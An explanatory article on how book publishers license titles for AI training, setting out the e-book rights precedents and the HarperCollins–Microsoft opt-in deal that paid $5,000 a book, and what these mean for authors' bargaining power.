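# Publisher licensing deals for AI training and the bargaining position of authors

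## Who can license a book for AI training

An AI training licence is a contract in which the holder of the rights in a work permits an AI developer to copy it to train a model, usually for a fee and a fixed term. Since 2024, book publishers have been selling these licences to companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to write by processing enormous quantities of text. The sellers include HarperCollins, one of the five largest US publishers of general books, and the academic publishers Wiley and Taylor & Francis. Most of the licensed books have contracts that predate the technology and do not mention it. Much of the dispute has been over whether such a contract lets the publisher sell training rights, and what the publisher owes the author if it does.

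### Training and retrieval

To train a model on a book, a developer first copies the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then runs the model over the tokens and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token. Copying a protected book requires either the copyright owner's permission or a legal exception. The most important exception in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without consent. Developers commonly argue that fair use covers training. If they are right, they don't need a training licence, which strongly affects what they will pay for one.

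A trained model can run without the book's file, and what it learned from the book is spread through its weights. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author*, the University of Sheffield's guidance for its staff, cautions that removing this material may be impossible. The fixed term of a training licence is therefore a weaker limit than it looks. When a three-year licence expires, the developer has to stop training new models on the book, but unless the contract provides otherwise, it can keep using a model trained in the first year.

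A retrieval licence lets an AI system look up a book when answering a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The book is stored in a database, and software searches the database and passes the relevant pages to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The licence may also allow the system to summarise or quote the book. A training licence is closer to a single sale, but a retrieval licence depends on continued access, so the use ends when the publisher withdraws the text. The two sides can also tie the price to how often the system consults the book.

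One contract can permit both training on a book and using it in a model's output, so the wording matters. The Authors Guild, the main professional organisation of US writers, describes a "training-only" licence in *AI Licensing* as one that requires the developer to block any use of the work in the model's output and expressly reserves output rights. The Guild wants licences to rule out book summaries, imitations of an author's style and outlines for sequels. These are the Guild's preferred terms, and a bare permission to copy for training would include none of them.

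### Exclusive licence and assignment

Copyright normally belongs first to the person who wrote the work, although an employer may own what staff write as part of their jobs. It consists of separate rights, such as the rights to copy, adapt and distribute the work, and the owner can grant some and keep others. A publishing contract specifies which rights the author grants to the publisher.

In trade publishing, meaning books for general readers, the usual contract is an exclusive licence. The author keeps the copyright and gives one publisher the sole right to issue the book in certain formats and territories. The contract also lists subsidiary rights, such as translation, which the publisher may sell to others, and sets the split, the percentages in which author and publisher divide that income. Most such contracts state that the author keeps all rights not granted, which are called reserved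 rights.

Older trade contracts don't mention AI training, and authors and publishers can interpret the omission differently. An author can argue that permission to publish a book doesn't include permission to train AI on it, so the author keeps that right. A publisher can answer that it holds the exclusive right to reproduce the text electronically, often along with a right to license it for databases, and that a training copy is an electronic reproduction. The Authors Guild takes the author's side and acknowledges that some publishers claim the right. The Guild represents authors' interests, so it is more significant that advice written for publishers comes close to its position. In Publishers Weekly, the US trade magazine, the consultant Ken Brooks told publishers in November 2024 to verify that they held the rights before selling anything, and warned that for older contracts they might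 have to go back to authors and agents to negotiate for them.

A trade author who holds the training right may still find it hard to sell alone. The publisher often has the final text file, which a developer may prefer to a scan, and it has its own exclusive rights to protect against what the model might output. The Guild therefore expects that both may have to sign for an in-print book. The publisher has a stronger claim to license retrieval, because publishers have long licensed abridgements and quotations, and the Guild accepts that retrieval uses fall more clearly within subsidiary rights. A trade publisher may thus be able to license a book for retrieval on its own but need the author's signature to license the same book for training.

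Academic and textbook publishers have commonly asked authors to assign their copyright. An assignment transfers all rights in the work except any the contract returns to the author, so the publisher can license the work for AI training. The author is entitled only to whatever share of the income the contract provides, which for a journal article is usually nothing. The Authors Guild maintains that publishers should ask even these authors for permission, because they might not have signed had they known their work would be used this way. This is an argument about fairness and does not change the publisher's legal title.

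The type of publisher only roughly predicts the type of contract, however, and many scholarly books are published under exclusive licences. At Sheffield, university policy leaves the copyright in most long-form work with the academics who wrote it. The university reports that some publishers are now asking authors to sign new terms covering AI training for books already in print, which suggests that those publishers may be unsure whether their existing contracts cover it.

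### Following one fee

In an invented example, a developer pays a publisher $8 million to train on 2,000 backlist titles, which are older books that are still available. The publisher must first decide how much of the money belongs to each book. Brooks reports that AI licences often amount to a price in cents per token, which would favour long books, and he suggests past sales as another basis for dividing the income. The simplest rule is a flat sum, here $4,000 a title. If the contract splits that equally between publisher and author, the author receives $2,000.

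Whether the author receives that $2,000 depends on the advance, which the publisher paid up front and later royalties must first repay. If the advance was $20,000 and the book has since earned $14,000 in royalties, the author does not owe the remaining $6,000 but receives no royalties until the book earns that amount.

If the publisher treats the licence as ordinary income under the contract, it credits the author's $2,000 share to their royalty account. This reduces the unearned balance to $4,000, but the author receives no money, and the publisher keeps the full $4,000 licence fee in cash. The credit benefits the author only if the book keeps selling, because royalties will then start sooner.

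If the publisher instead pays the author directly, outside the royalty account, it pays $2,000 at once and the unearned balance stays at $6,000. An agent charging the customary 15 per cent would take $300 of the payment.

If *F* is the fee for the book, *s* the author's share and *U* the unearned balance, direct payment brings the author *s* × *F*. Payment through the royalty account brings *s* × *F* − *U*, or nothing if that figure is below zero. A larger share does not necessarily help an author paid through the account. The Guild recommends giving the author 75 or 80 per cent of a training-only licence when the publisher takes part and supplies the file. At 80 per cent, the author's share in the example rises to $3,200, but with $6,000 still unearned, the author receives none of it through the account.

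Publishers have a case for setting AI licensing fees against an author's advance, since they took the risk on the advance and contracts routinely treat subsidiary income this way. But that case assumes the advance paid for the training right. If the author reserved that right, the fee comes from a separate agreement, and there is no obvious reason to count it against the advance.

### Four ways of dealing with the author

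A publisher with a prospective buyer can ask authors for consent book by book. Under an opt-in, which HarperCollins used, it licenses a work only if the author agrees. Under an opt-out, it announces the deal and includes every work whose author does not object in time. Letters may go unanswered because authors have moved, changed agents or died, and their heirs may not know that a contract exists. For an old backlist, the size of the deal may therefore depend on whether the publisher treats no reply as consent.

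The publisher can also license a book without consulting the author, relying on the rights it believes it holds. The author may then learn of the deal from a royalty statement or the news. Finally, authors can give a collective body a mandate to act for them. The body grants a collective licence covering the works of many rightsholders and distributes the proceeds. Such bodies have handled photocopying fees for decades. Authors who join make one choice for all the works the mandate covers, although the terms may let them hold some titles back.

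None of the four follows automatically from the contract. A publisher that owns the copyright may still ask authors for permission, to keep the goodwill of people whose next book it wants, while one with a doubtful claim may go ahead without asking. An author who signs an opt-in form may be granting a right that the original contract never gave. Sheffield advises its academics to check which rights the form covers and for how long, whether one company or several will get them, and whether the payment is a single sum or recurs with each new deal. It also matters whether authors can withdraw later.

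### Outside options

A party's bargaining position is the value of its outside option, meaning what it can do and what it gets without a deal. If a developer can buy and scan a printed copy for $50 and values the legal risk of doing so at $950, it will pay at most $1,000 for a licence that gives it nothing more than the scan would, however good the book is. Most of that ceiling is legal risk, which shrinks if courts accept that training is fair use. The author's outside option depends first on the contract. An author who has reserved the training right can keep the book out of a deal, license it elsewhere or wait for a better offer, but refusing changes nothing for an author who has assigned the copyright. Even a firm right to refuse is worth little money if the developer doesn't need any particular title. An outside option can also lose value over time, and Sheffield notes that some authors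 may feel pressed to sign now because the chance may not come again.

### The market in late 2026

Book publishers and authors can make three kinds of AI deal. The best known is a licence to train on a publisher's existing titles. Publishers Weekly surveyed these licences in September 2026, in an article that Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) quotes at length. HarperCollins sold a three-year licence at $5,000 a title, and Wiley reported $49 million in AI licensing revenue for its 2026 financial year. The second kind adds AI features to books. Google has a partnership with Penguin Random House, Macmillan, Bloomsbury and three other publishers that lets readers ask questions about the e-books they buy from Google Play, which is much closer to retrieval than to training. In the third kind, authors and publishers can themselves offer works for licensing through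 platforms such as Created by Humans, a partner of the Authors Guild.

Some licensing offers never become public deals. For *What Publishing Leaders Say About AI When They're Not on Panels* (2026), the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen interviewed 14 people in the business between December 2025 and February 2026. The interviewers were told of a mid-sized physics publisher whose would-be licensee refused to identify itself or explain what it wanted the content for. The publisher had no policy or precedent to judge the offer by, and turned it down.

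Lawsuits have multiplied alongside the deals. *Master List of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), a running list on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, included 51 US copyright suits in mid-September 2025 and 90 by March 2026. The same site's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) shows 128 by 19 July. These totals cover music, film and news as well as books, and include cases that have since settled or failed. For books alone, Publishers Weekly counted at least 15 suits by authors and roughly 10 by publishers. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright suits of all kinds in that month.

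The publisher Hachette has sued Google, while Macmillan and Penguin Random House have joined Google in the e-book venture. Early US rulings on fair use differ, according to a summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026). The next is due from Sidney Stein, the federal judge in Manhattan overseeing the combined cases against OpenAI. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November.

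## How authors and publishers fought over e-book rights

When e-books became a business around 2000, most older books had contracts that were written for paper and did not mention e-books, and authors and publishers both claimed the digital rights. Freelance journalists were already in court over electronic databases. The rulings in these disputes are the closest precedent for deciding who can license an old book for AI training.

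### The law on new uses

A "new use" dispute begins when someone holds a licence to use a work in one way and a later technology makes another use possible. In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC* (2001), the earlier of the two main e-book rulings, Judge Sidney Stein took his rule from older cases about films. Stein is now handling the OpenAI cases.

In 1930 Harry Bartsch acquired the film rights in the play *Maytime*, which later passed through Warner Bros. to MGM. MGM licensed its film of the play for television in 1958, and Bartsch's side sued, arguing that film rights did not include television. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for MGM in 1968. Judge Henry Friendly thought it hopeless to reconstruct what people had intended almost forty years earlier. In his view, a licensee could pursue any use that could "reasonably be said to fall within the medium"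 described in the licence. He also worried that the two sides might otherwise deadlock, so that nobody could show the work on television.

The same court considered the question again in 1998. Igor Stravinsky had licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney in 1939 for the film *Fantasia*, and Disney released the film on video in 1991. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that a court should adopt the more reasonable reading of the words, without favouring licensors or licensees, and that a party that wanted an exception should have negotiated for one. The court held that Disney's licence was broad enough to include video.

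New York's state courts have sometimes been stricter. In 1991 one held that a right to broadcast by television, or by similar devices "now known or hereafter to be made known", did not cover videocassettes. New York law governed the contracts in both e-book cases, so each side could find some support in earlier rulings.

### Random House and Rosetta Books

Rosetta Books opened its e-book business on 26 February 2001, and Random House sued the next day. The dispute concerned eight novels: five by Kurt Vonnegut, including *Slaughterhouse-Five*, two by William Styron and one by Robert B. Parker. Rosetta had bought the e-book rights directly from the authors. Random House relied on contracts from 1961 to 1982 that gave it the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". It argued that an e-book is a book because it contains the author's complete text for someone to read. According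 to RosettaBooks' *Legal Archive* (2002), the company's own account of the case, Random House claimed the electronic rights to its entire backlist of nearly 21,000 titles.

On 11 July 2001 Stein refused to stop Rosetta's sales while the case continued. He looked first at the paragraph containing the disputed phrase, "book form". There the authors had separately granted rights to book-club editions, reprints, Braille and the like, and those grants would have been pointless if "book form" already covered every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out some of the rights on the publisher's printed form, so they evidently had not meant to hand over everything. People in the trade generally took "book form" to mean an English-language hardcover for sale in North America.

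Random House also pointed to a clause in the Vonnegut contracts covering "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed", but Stein read it as covering only photocopying. Some of the authors had also promised not to publish competing material, and Random House inferred that they had granted it the e-book rights. Stein replied that only the words of the grant determine what an author grants. If the authors had broken their promise, Random House could sue them for breach of contract, but it could not sue Rosetta for copyright infringement on that ground.

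Stein also explained why the film cases did not help Random House. A film on videocassette is still a film, but he considered an e-book a different medium from print, because it needs software and a device and lets readers search the text, add notes and follow links. A studio makes a new work out of the play or music it licenses, while a publisher sells the author's own words. He saw no reason to think established publishers were more likely than start-ups to develop digital technology, so he did not expect a ruling for authors to hold the technology back.

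The appeal was less encouraging for authors. In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Stein's order on 8 March 2002 without saying who would ultimately win. The judges found "some appeal" in the argument that an e-book is simply a form of book. They said that deciding the point would require evidence about how e-books worked and what people in the trade had reasonably expected when they signed.

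No court ever heard that evidence, because the two companies settled in December 2002, with neither paying the other. Publishers Weekly reported in *Rosetta, Random House Settle E-book Lawsuit* (2002) that Rosetta kept the eight novels and that Random House agreed to license it several dozen more titles in return for a share of the revenue. The Authors Guild's director, Paul Aiken, said that authors now had a precedent that the old contracts did not grant e-book rights. But the precedent was only one trial judge's opinion at a preliminary stage, and other judges were free to reject it.

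In December 2009, Random House chairman Markus Dohle wrote to literary agents asserting that older grants to publish "in book form" or "in all editions" included electronic rights. In its response, which Publishers Weekly covered in *Authors Guild Calls Dohle Letter Regrettable and Unhelpful*, the Authors Guild pointed out that Random House had added an electronic rights clause to its standard contract in March 1994. The Guild argued that Random House added the clause because its authors had not granted those rights before.

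### *Julie of the Wolves*

The next major ruling favoured the print publisher, because the contract was different. In 1971 Jean Craighead George signed a contract with Harper & Row, now HarperCollins, for the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*, with a $2,000 advance and royalties of 10 to 15 per cent. The book won the Newbery Medal and sold more than 3.8 million copies. In 2010 a new e-book publisher, Open Road, offered George half of the revenue from a digital edition. George preferred to stay with HarperCollins if it would match the offer, but HarperCollins proposed 25 per cent. She signed with Open Road in April 2011, after it promised to cover her if HarperCollins brought a claim. HarperCollins sued Open Road that December, after the e-book went on sale. George died before she could testify.

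Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled for HarperCollins in *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP* on 14 March 2014. Like Vonnegut and Styron, George had granted the right to publish "in book form", but her grant did not include the word "print", which Stein had read as referring to paper. Buchwald noted the difference but did not decide whether it was enough to give HarperCollins the e-book rights, because paragraph 20 of the contract settled the question.

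That paragraph covered use of the novel in "storage and retrieval and information systems", and through "computer, computer-stored, mechanical or other electronic means now known or hereafter invented". The publisher could not license such uses without the author's written consent, and the two would divide the proceeds equally. Another paragraph gave the publisher the exclusive right to sell those subsidiary rights. Buchwald held that e-books were a later-invented version of the electronic means the contract described, even though no commercial market for e-books existed in 1971.

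Both the Vonnegut contracts and George's contained "hereafter" language, but Vonnegut's clause covered future forms of photocopying, while George's covered future electronic means of any kind. Open Road tried to narrow George's clause by asking Buchwald to ignore the words "and/or", so that the electronic means would describe only storage and retrieval systems. She refused to rewrite the contract. George's own literary agency, Curtis Brown, had drafted the clause in 1967 and asked for it to be included.

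The clause let George refuse e-book licences but not grant them. She could stop HarperCollins from licensing an e-book to another company, but she could not license one to Open Road herself, because she had given HarperCollins the exclusive right to sell such licences. A third-party edition therefore needed the consent of both. Open Road warned that this might leave readers without any e-book. Buchwald took the danger seriously but said that it followed from what the parties had agreed.

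The contract also reserved to George all rights she had not specifically granted, including rights that might come into existence later, but this didn't help her either. Buchwald, following Leval, treated the reservation as a truism. An author keeps whatever she has not granted, but the clause does not settle what she granted. Stein had taken the same view of the reserved film and broadcasting rights in the Rosetta contracts.

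Eight months later, the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch reported that Buchwald had permanently barred Open Road from selling the e-book, along with any other HarperCollins title whose contract contained exactly the same wording. She also denied HarperCollins's request for $1.1 million in legal fees. She had already cautioned that her main ruling might matter little beyond this contract, since modern contracts deal with e-books explicitly.

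### Twenty-five per cent

George's dispute was really about the difference between Open Road's 50 per cent and HarperCollins's 25 per cent, and no court ruled on it. The contract's equal split applied to licences that HarperCollins sold to other companies. HarperCollins had offered 25 per cent for its own e-book edition, and Buchwald did not decide whether it had the right to publish one. Open Road argued that HarperCollins's refusal to pay half breached the contract, but only George could have brought that claim.

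When the e-book market began, there was no settled royalty rate. Publishers Weekly (1999) found e-book royalties from 15 to 50 per cent. In November 2000 Random House announced that it would share net e-book revenue equally with authors, and Reid (2000), in *Random House Unveils New Royalty Agreement for E-Authors*, expected the decision to set the industry's standard for years. Agents had argued that publishers would save the cost of paper and warehouses. But the standard among large trade publishers became 25 per cent of net receipts, the money a publisher receives after the retailer has taken its share.

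Publishers could probably hold to that figure because new contracts granted e-book rights together with print rights. An author with a new book usually could not sell the print edition to one house and the e-book to another that paid more. Authors with old contracts sometimes could, and companies such as Open Road offered those authors half.

The Authors Guild objected to the 25 per cent e-book royalty by comparing what author and publisher each earned from a hardcover and from an e-book. In an invented example with typical terms, a hardcover has a list price of $26 and the bookseller pays the publisher $13. The author's royalty is 15 per cent of the list price, or $3.90, and printing, shipping and returns cost $4, which leaves the publisher $5.10. The e-book sells for $12 and the retailer keeps 30 per cent, so the publisher receives $8.40. The author's 25 per cent share of that is $2.10,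 and digital costs of 50 cents a copy leave the publisher $5.80. When a reader switches from the hardcover to the e-book, the author loses $1.80 and the publisher gains 70 cents.

An even split would reverse this, giving the author $4.20 and the publisher $3.70. Out of that, the publisher would still have to pay for editing, publicity and the advance. The comparison also depends on which printed edition the e-book replaces. The author earns only $1.20 on a $16 paperback with a 7.5 per cent royalty, so a reader who switches from that edition to the e-book increases the author's income even at the 25 per cent rate.

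### Random House and the Wylie agency

The quarrel over old titles reached a crisis in July 2010, seven months after Dohle's letter, when the literary agent Andrew Wylie began publishing e-books himself through a new imprint, Odyssey Editions, with 20 titles. Harvard Magazine's *Random House wins literary standoff with Andrew Wylie's agency* (2010), drawing on the New York Times, reported that Random House stopped doing business with the agency and refused to buy new books from any of its more than 700 clients. The two sides settled by late August. Random House took the electronic rights to 13 of the titles, and Odyssey kept the other seven.

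Wylie could cite Stein's opinion but still gave up most of the list within weeks. Random House didn't need to win the argument about old contracts because it could refuse to sign new ones. An agent who fights for a few backlist titles puts every other client's next book at risk, including those of clients with no stake in the dispute. The boycott must have hurt Random House too, since its competitors could sign the authors it turned away. But a large publisher can go without one agency's new books for a summer more easily than an agency can go without one of its largest customers.

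### The freelancers' case

The freelance journalists who sued the New York Times won a much clearer victory than any book author did. Jonathan Tasini and five other writers sold 21 articles to the Times, Newsday and Sports Illustrated between 1990 and 1993. The publishers licensed the text to the database company LexisNexis, and the Times also licensed its articles for CD-ROMs. None of the writers' contracts permitted this.

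Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Copyright Act lets a newspaper or magazine publisher reproduce a freelance article only as part of the original issue, a revision of that issue, or a later issue in the same series. The publishers argued that a database containing every article from an issue was a revision of it. On 25 June 2001, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *New York Times Co. v. Tasini*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion focused on what users see. Microfilm shows an article in its place within the whole issue, but a database search brings up the article by itself. Ginsburg compared the database to a 400-page novel that quotes a sonnet, which is not a revision of the poem.

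In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that freelancers would gain much. The publishers' lawyer had told the Court that the Times had required electronic rights from freelancers since 1995, with no effect on their pay. According to *Nightmare on 43rd Street* (1995), in the London journalists' newsletter Freelance, the new terms asked writers to accept that their articles were "works made for hire", meaning that the law treats the commissioning company as the author. Writers who signed would have no rights left to sell.

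The Times changed its contracts six years before it lost in the Supreme Court, and Random House changed its own seven years before Stein ruled. Both acted once they saw that the new use might be valuable, so the later rulings mattered only for work they had acquired on the old terms.

The Times took that older work down. Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Rules for Freelance Writers* (2001) put the number of affected articles at about 115,000, by 27,000 writers, from 1980 to 1995. The Times offered to keep articles online if their writers gave it the rights. The National Writers Union sued over this waiver, and the Times later stopped advertising it under an agreement with the Authors Guild. LexisNexis had little reason to bargain. Its general counsel said it had three billion documents and the deletions would make no material financial difference. The writers had established their right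 to refuse, but databases could do without the work of most of them.

Compensation for the past took much longer. The Guild and other organisations brought a class action and reached a settlement in 2005 that capped the publishers' liability at $18 million. In 2007 the Second Circuit ruled that it had no power to approve payments to writers who had not registered their copyrights. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2010. In 2011 the appeals court rejected the settlement again, this time as unfair to those writers (Bucher, 2014).

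A judge approved a revised agreement in June 2014, and publishers then lodged 41,000 objections to individual claims. The cheques went out in April 2018. The Authors Guild's *$9 Million Is Paid to Freelance Writers in 17-Year-Old Copyright Suit* (2018) gives the total as $9,456,000 for 2,494 writers. The average was about $3,800, but a few writers received hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most probably got much less. Writers had claimed for about 600,000 articles, so the payout was less than $16 per article claimed.

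### How far the precedents reach AI training

The e-book rulings suggest that who holds AI training rights to backlist titles will depend on the wording of each contract. If a contract grants only the right to print and publish "in book form", the publisher's claim to those rights looks weak. Stein thought that even an e-book, which offers the same words to the same readers, fell outside that grant. A contract like George's gives the publisher a much better claim, but the publisher would need the author's written consent and would owe her half of the proceeds, so a developer would need both to sign. The phrase "storage and retrieval" in George's clause fits a retrieval licence particularly well.

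The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* rejects the comparison with e-books, arguing that training is not a new format, market or distribution method for a book. Subsidiary rights clauses let a publisher license editions that people can read, such as translations and abridgements, but training produces nothing for anyone to read. The film cases support this. Friendly's test was whether the new use belonged to the medium in the licence. Television and video brought the same film to viewers by another route, whereas a developer that trains a model on a novel is not publishing the novel.

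This is a strong reply to a publisher that relies on its right to publish, but it's weaker against a broad electronic clause. George's contract referred to "use" of the work by electronic means, and a publisher with that wording could argue that it covers training whether or not anyone reads the result. The Guild considers such readings of "other electronic rights" clauses mistaken, and adds that publishers typically have to consult the author or get the author's approval before they license those rights. An author who only has a right to be consulted cannot stop the deal.

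The Guild also relies on the reserved rights clause, but after Stein and Buchwald, that clause is unlikely to help authors much in a New York court. Authors may have similar difficulty using the AI clauses in publishers' new contracts as evidence of what the old ones covered. They could adapt the Guild's 1994 argument and ask why a publisher would request training rights now if its old contracts already contained them. That is a fair question, but Buchwald gave no weight to George's later contracts when she interpreted the one from 1971.

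An author who has kept the training right still takes a risk by selling it without the publisher. Many contracts forbid the author to publish, or allow others to publish, material that would hurt the book's sales. Stein did not decide whether the Rosetta authors had broken such promises. A publisher that feared competition from a model's output might claim that an author's own AI licence breaks the same promise, so an indemnity like the one George obtained from Open Road would be worth asking for.

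The economics of e-books and AI licensing have less in common. Open Road offered George half because it could not sell *Julie of the Wolves* without permission from someone who held the e-book rights, and readers who wanted that novel would not accept a different one. An AI developer can argue fair use, which the publishers in *Tasini* did not, and can usually do without any one title. The author's position is therefore closer to that of the freelancers facing LexisNexis than to George's, and an author who wins the AI rights from a publisher in court could find that developers do not have to buy them.

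The Times could limit its liability to the freelancers by deleting their articles, but an AI developer cannot readily remove a single book from a model it has already trained. If courts decide that training needed permission, authors may therefore have more leverage over past copying than the freelancers had.

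## HarperCollins and Microsoft: an opt-in offer of $5,000 a book

In 2024, HarperCollins agreed to license part of its nonfiction backlist to a technology company for AI training at $5,000 a title, including only books whose authors opted in. No other US trade publisher of its size had disclosed such a deal. By contrast, HarperCollins had earlier gone to court to keep control of the e-book of *Julie of the Wolves*.

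### How the offer became public

HarperCollins did not announce the deal. On 15 November 2024 the writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted screenshots on Bluesky of an email about *Santa's Husband*, his 2017 picture book. The Bookseller, the British trade magazine, printed part of the text. In the email, the literary agency that had represented the book passed on a request from HarperCollins to include it in a deal with "a large tech company" covering "a broad swath of nonfiction books". *Santa's Husband* is fiction, so it does not seem to fit that description. The agency added that HarperCollins had to keep the company's name confidential. Kibblesmith declined and called the offer "abominable".

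The following Monday HarperCollins confirmed the deal to reporters (404 Media, *HarperCollins Confirms It Has a Deal to Sell Authors' Work*) but did not name the buyer. According to Publishers Lunch (2024), Bloomberg's Hannah Miller and Dina Bass learned from one unnamed person that it was Microsoft. The company reportedly wanted the books for a model it had not yet announced and had no plans to generate new books without human authors. Microsoft declined to comment, and the identification still rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

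Cader (2024) wrote in *Harper Strikes Deal to License Nonfiction Books for AI* that HarperCollins had briefed some agents and begun with offers to "a modest set of authors". The Authors Guild soon described requests to thousands of authors. The requests also went to writers in Britain and Canada, and to more than 150 in Australia.

### The terms

The buyer pays $5,000 for each title whose author agrees, and the author and HarperCollins take $2,500 each. HarperCollins pays the author's share directly, outside the advance. The fullest account of the other terms is the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024), which draws on a conversation with the head of HarperCollins Australia. The licence is non-exclusive, so other developers could license the same books. It lasts three years, after which the buyer must renew it or stop using the books to train, fine-tune or test its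 models. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts.)

The buyer also agreed that its models would reproduce "no more than 200 consecutive words and/or 5 percent of a book's text", according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The Australian account adds that the limit applies across all the outputs in one user session. In a book of 75,000 words, 5 per cent is 3,750 words, so a user could obtain 18 passages of 200 words before reaching that limit. In a picture book of 600 words, 5 per cent is 30 words, while 200 words is a third of the book. The phrase "and/or", which Open Road had disputed in George's contract, leaves it unclear whether the buyer must always stay under both limits. The Australian society also asked what would prevent a user from collecting a book in small pieces over many sessions.

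Accounts of the promise about pirated books differ. Publishers Weekly reported an agreement not to train on pirated content. The Guild described a pledge not to scrape text from piracy websites, and the Australian society described one not to scrape an agreed list of such sites. The Australian version is the most specific and the narrowest. It would not stop the buyer from scraping a site missing from the list, or from using copies someone else had already downloaded.

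The Transparency Coalition's *HarperCollins, Microsoft AI deal sets first public price for training data* (2024) pointed out that the pledge binds only the licensee. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses models from OpenAI, which is not a party to the deal. Authors suing OpenAI say it had already trained models on books from LibGen, a pirate library.

The buyer must also forbid commercial users from infringing the books' copyright, monitor for infringement, and act promptly on reported breaches. The public terms don't mention summaries or imitations of an author's style, which the Guild wants licences to prohibit. The Australian society noted that the terms also omit authors' rights to be credited and not to have false statements attributed to them, a particular concern for nonfiction writers.

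### A yes or no

Kibblesmith could only accept or refuse the offer. Literary Hub's *HarperCollins is selling their authors' work to AI tech* quotes the email he received, which said that "several hundred authors" had agreed to the terms and that individual negotiation was no longer possible. The Guild understood that HarperCollins had used comments from agents and authors in drafting the contract addendum, so some people had been able to influence the wording, but authors who heard about the offer later could not.

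The journalist Alice Robb received the same offer for her 2018 book *Why We Dream* and described her decision in Bloomberg, as summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. She had one week to choose, and her agent would not make the choice for her. She accepted, though she was not sure she was right. She reasoned that developers had probably already trained on her book and that refusing would not undo that. By this logic, an author who turns down $2,500 protects the book only from future training by this buyer, without knowing whether the buyer needs it.

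David Wolman and Julian Smith, by contrast, declined the offer for their book *Aloha Rodeo*. The Daily Dot's *'This is a land grab'* reports that they were already leaning towards no when they asked four chatbots for advice. Three recommended refusing, and the fourth, Microsoft's Copilot, avoided a firm answer.

For many authors, secrecy about the buyer was a bigger obstacle than the price. Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy, largely because they did not know who the buyer was. The buyer's identity mattered because Microsoft is a defendant in the Guild's lawsuit over past copying, and some authors would not want to sell to a company that their professional body is suing. The Guild assured members that accepting the offer would not reduce any damages they might be owed.

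Gottlieb also doubted the value of the three-year limit, and the Australian society thought it could affect what authors earn. If the buyer builds each new model on the last, it has little reason to pay for a second term, and $2,500 may be all the author receives.

### What $2,500 is worth

Robb compared the offer with writers' earnings, citing the Guild's figure of $20,000 for the median annual income of full-time US authors, and £7,000 for professional writers in Britain. Spread over three years, $2,500 is about $833 a year, or 4 per cent of the US median. An agent's 15 per cent commission would reduce it to about $708. For a British writer, $833 was roughly £660 at the exchange rate of the time, or 9 per cent of the British income figure.

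Co-authors and illustrators have to share the payment. Kibblesmith and his illustrator, A. P. Quach, would have received $1,250 each. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, observed that an author with many books does much better. Ten titles would bring in $25,000, more than the median author earns in a year, for work finished long ago.

The price was $5,000 for every title, whatever its length or sales. That is just under 7 cents a word for a 75,000-word book, 2.5 cents for a 200,000-word biography, and more than $8 for a 600-word picture book. A flat fee spares both sides the work of valuing each book. It is most attractive to authors whose books have stopped selling, since they no longer collect royalties and are likelier to see the offer as free money. The economist Emily Oster thought this was deliberate because Microsoft wanted to establish that the right to train on a book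 is worth $5,000: "You can't do that by going to the latest bestseller."

The price is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for all its training data. A 75,000-word book contains roughly 100,000 tokens, so $5,000 a book works out at 5 cents a token. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the OpenAI litigation, puts the largest publicly disclosed training sets at about 18 trillion tokens by late 2024, which would cost $900 billion at that rate. Paying $5,000 a book makes sense only for a small, carefully chosen supplement. A thousand such books would make up less than 0.001 per cent of a training set that size, so a developer can easily do without any author who refuses.

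### HarperCollins's case for the deal

HarperCollins called the offer attractive and said part of its job was to present authors with opportunities while protecting the value of their books and the income it shares with them. It argued that the deal's narrow scope and limits on output protected both. It defended its half of the fee by citing the work of arranging the deal and preparing the files.

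The immediate income was modest for a company of its size. If authors accepted the offer for 2,000 titles, HarperCollins would receive $5 million, a fiftieth of the $250 million that its parent, News Corp, reportedly obtained for licensing Wall Street Journal content. The company seems to have cared at least as much about establishing that developers should pay as about the income. Publishers Weekly reported that HarperCollins's chief digital officer, Chantal Restivo-Alessi, told a rights meeting in September 2025 that publishers who stay out of the conversation cannot shape it, and that the value of rights was rising.

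### Responses from authors' organisations

Many individual authors reacted angrily. Kibblesmith wrote that he might accept a billion dollars, or any sum that meant he never had to work again, "since that's the ultimate goal of this technology". He was less gloomy about readers. Nieman Lab (2024) quotes his prediction of separate markets for people who want to connect with a human writer and people content with text made to order by a computer.

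The professional bodies were friendlier. The Guild praised HarperCollins for asking each author and objected mainly to the equal split, which it thought far too generous to the publisher. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Writers' Union Cautiously Optimistic About Emerging AI Licensing Market* called $5,000 "a solid opening bid" but found the buyer's anonymity unacceptable. In Britain, The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* judged that the deal appeared to meet the Society of Authors' demand for "explicit, specific consent", which was a condition for any licensing, not an endorsement of this offer. In May 2024 the Society's members had passed a resolution, reported by The Bookseller, saying they did not consent to AI developers using their work.

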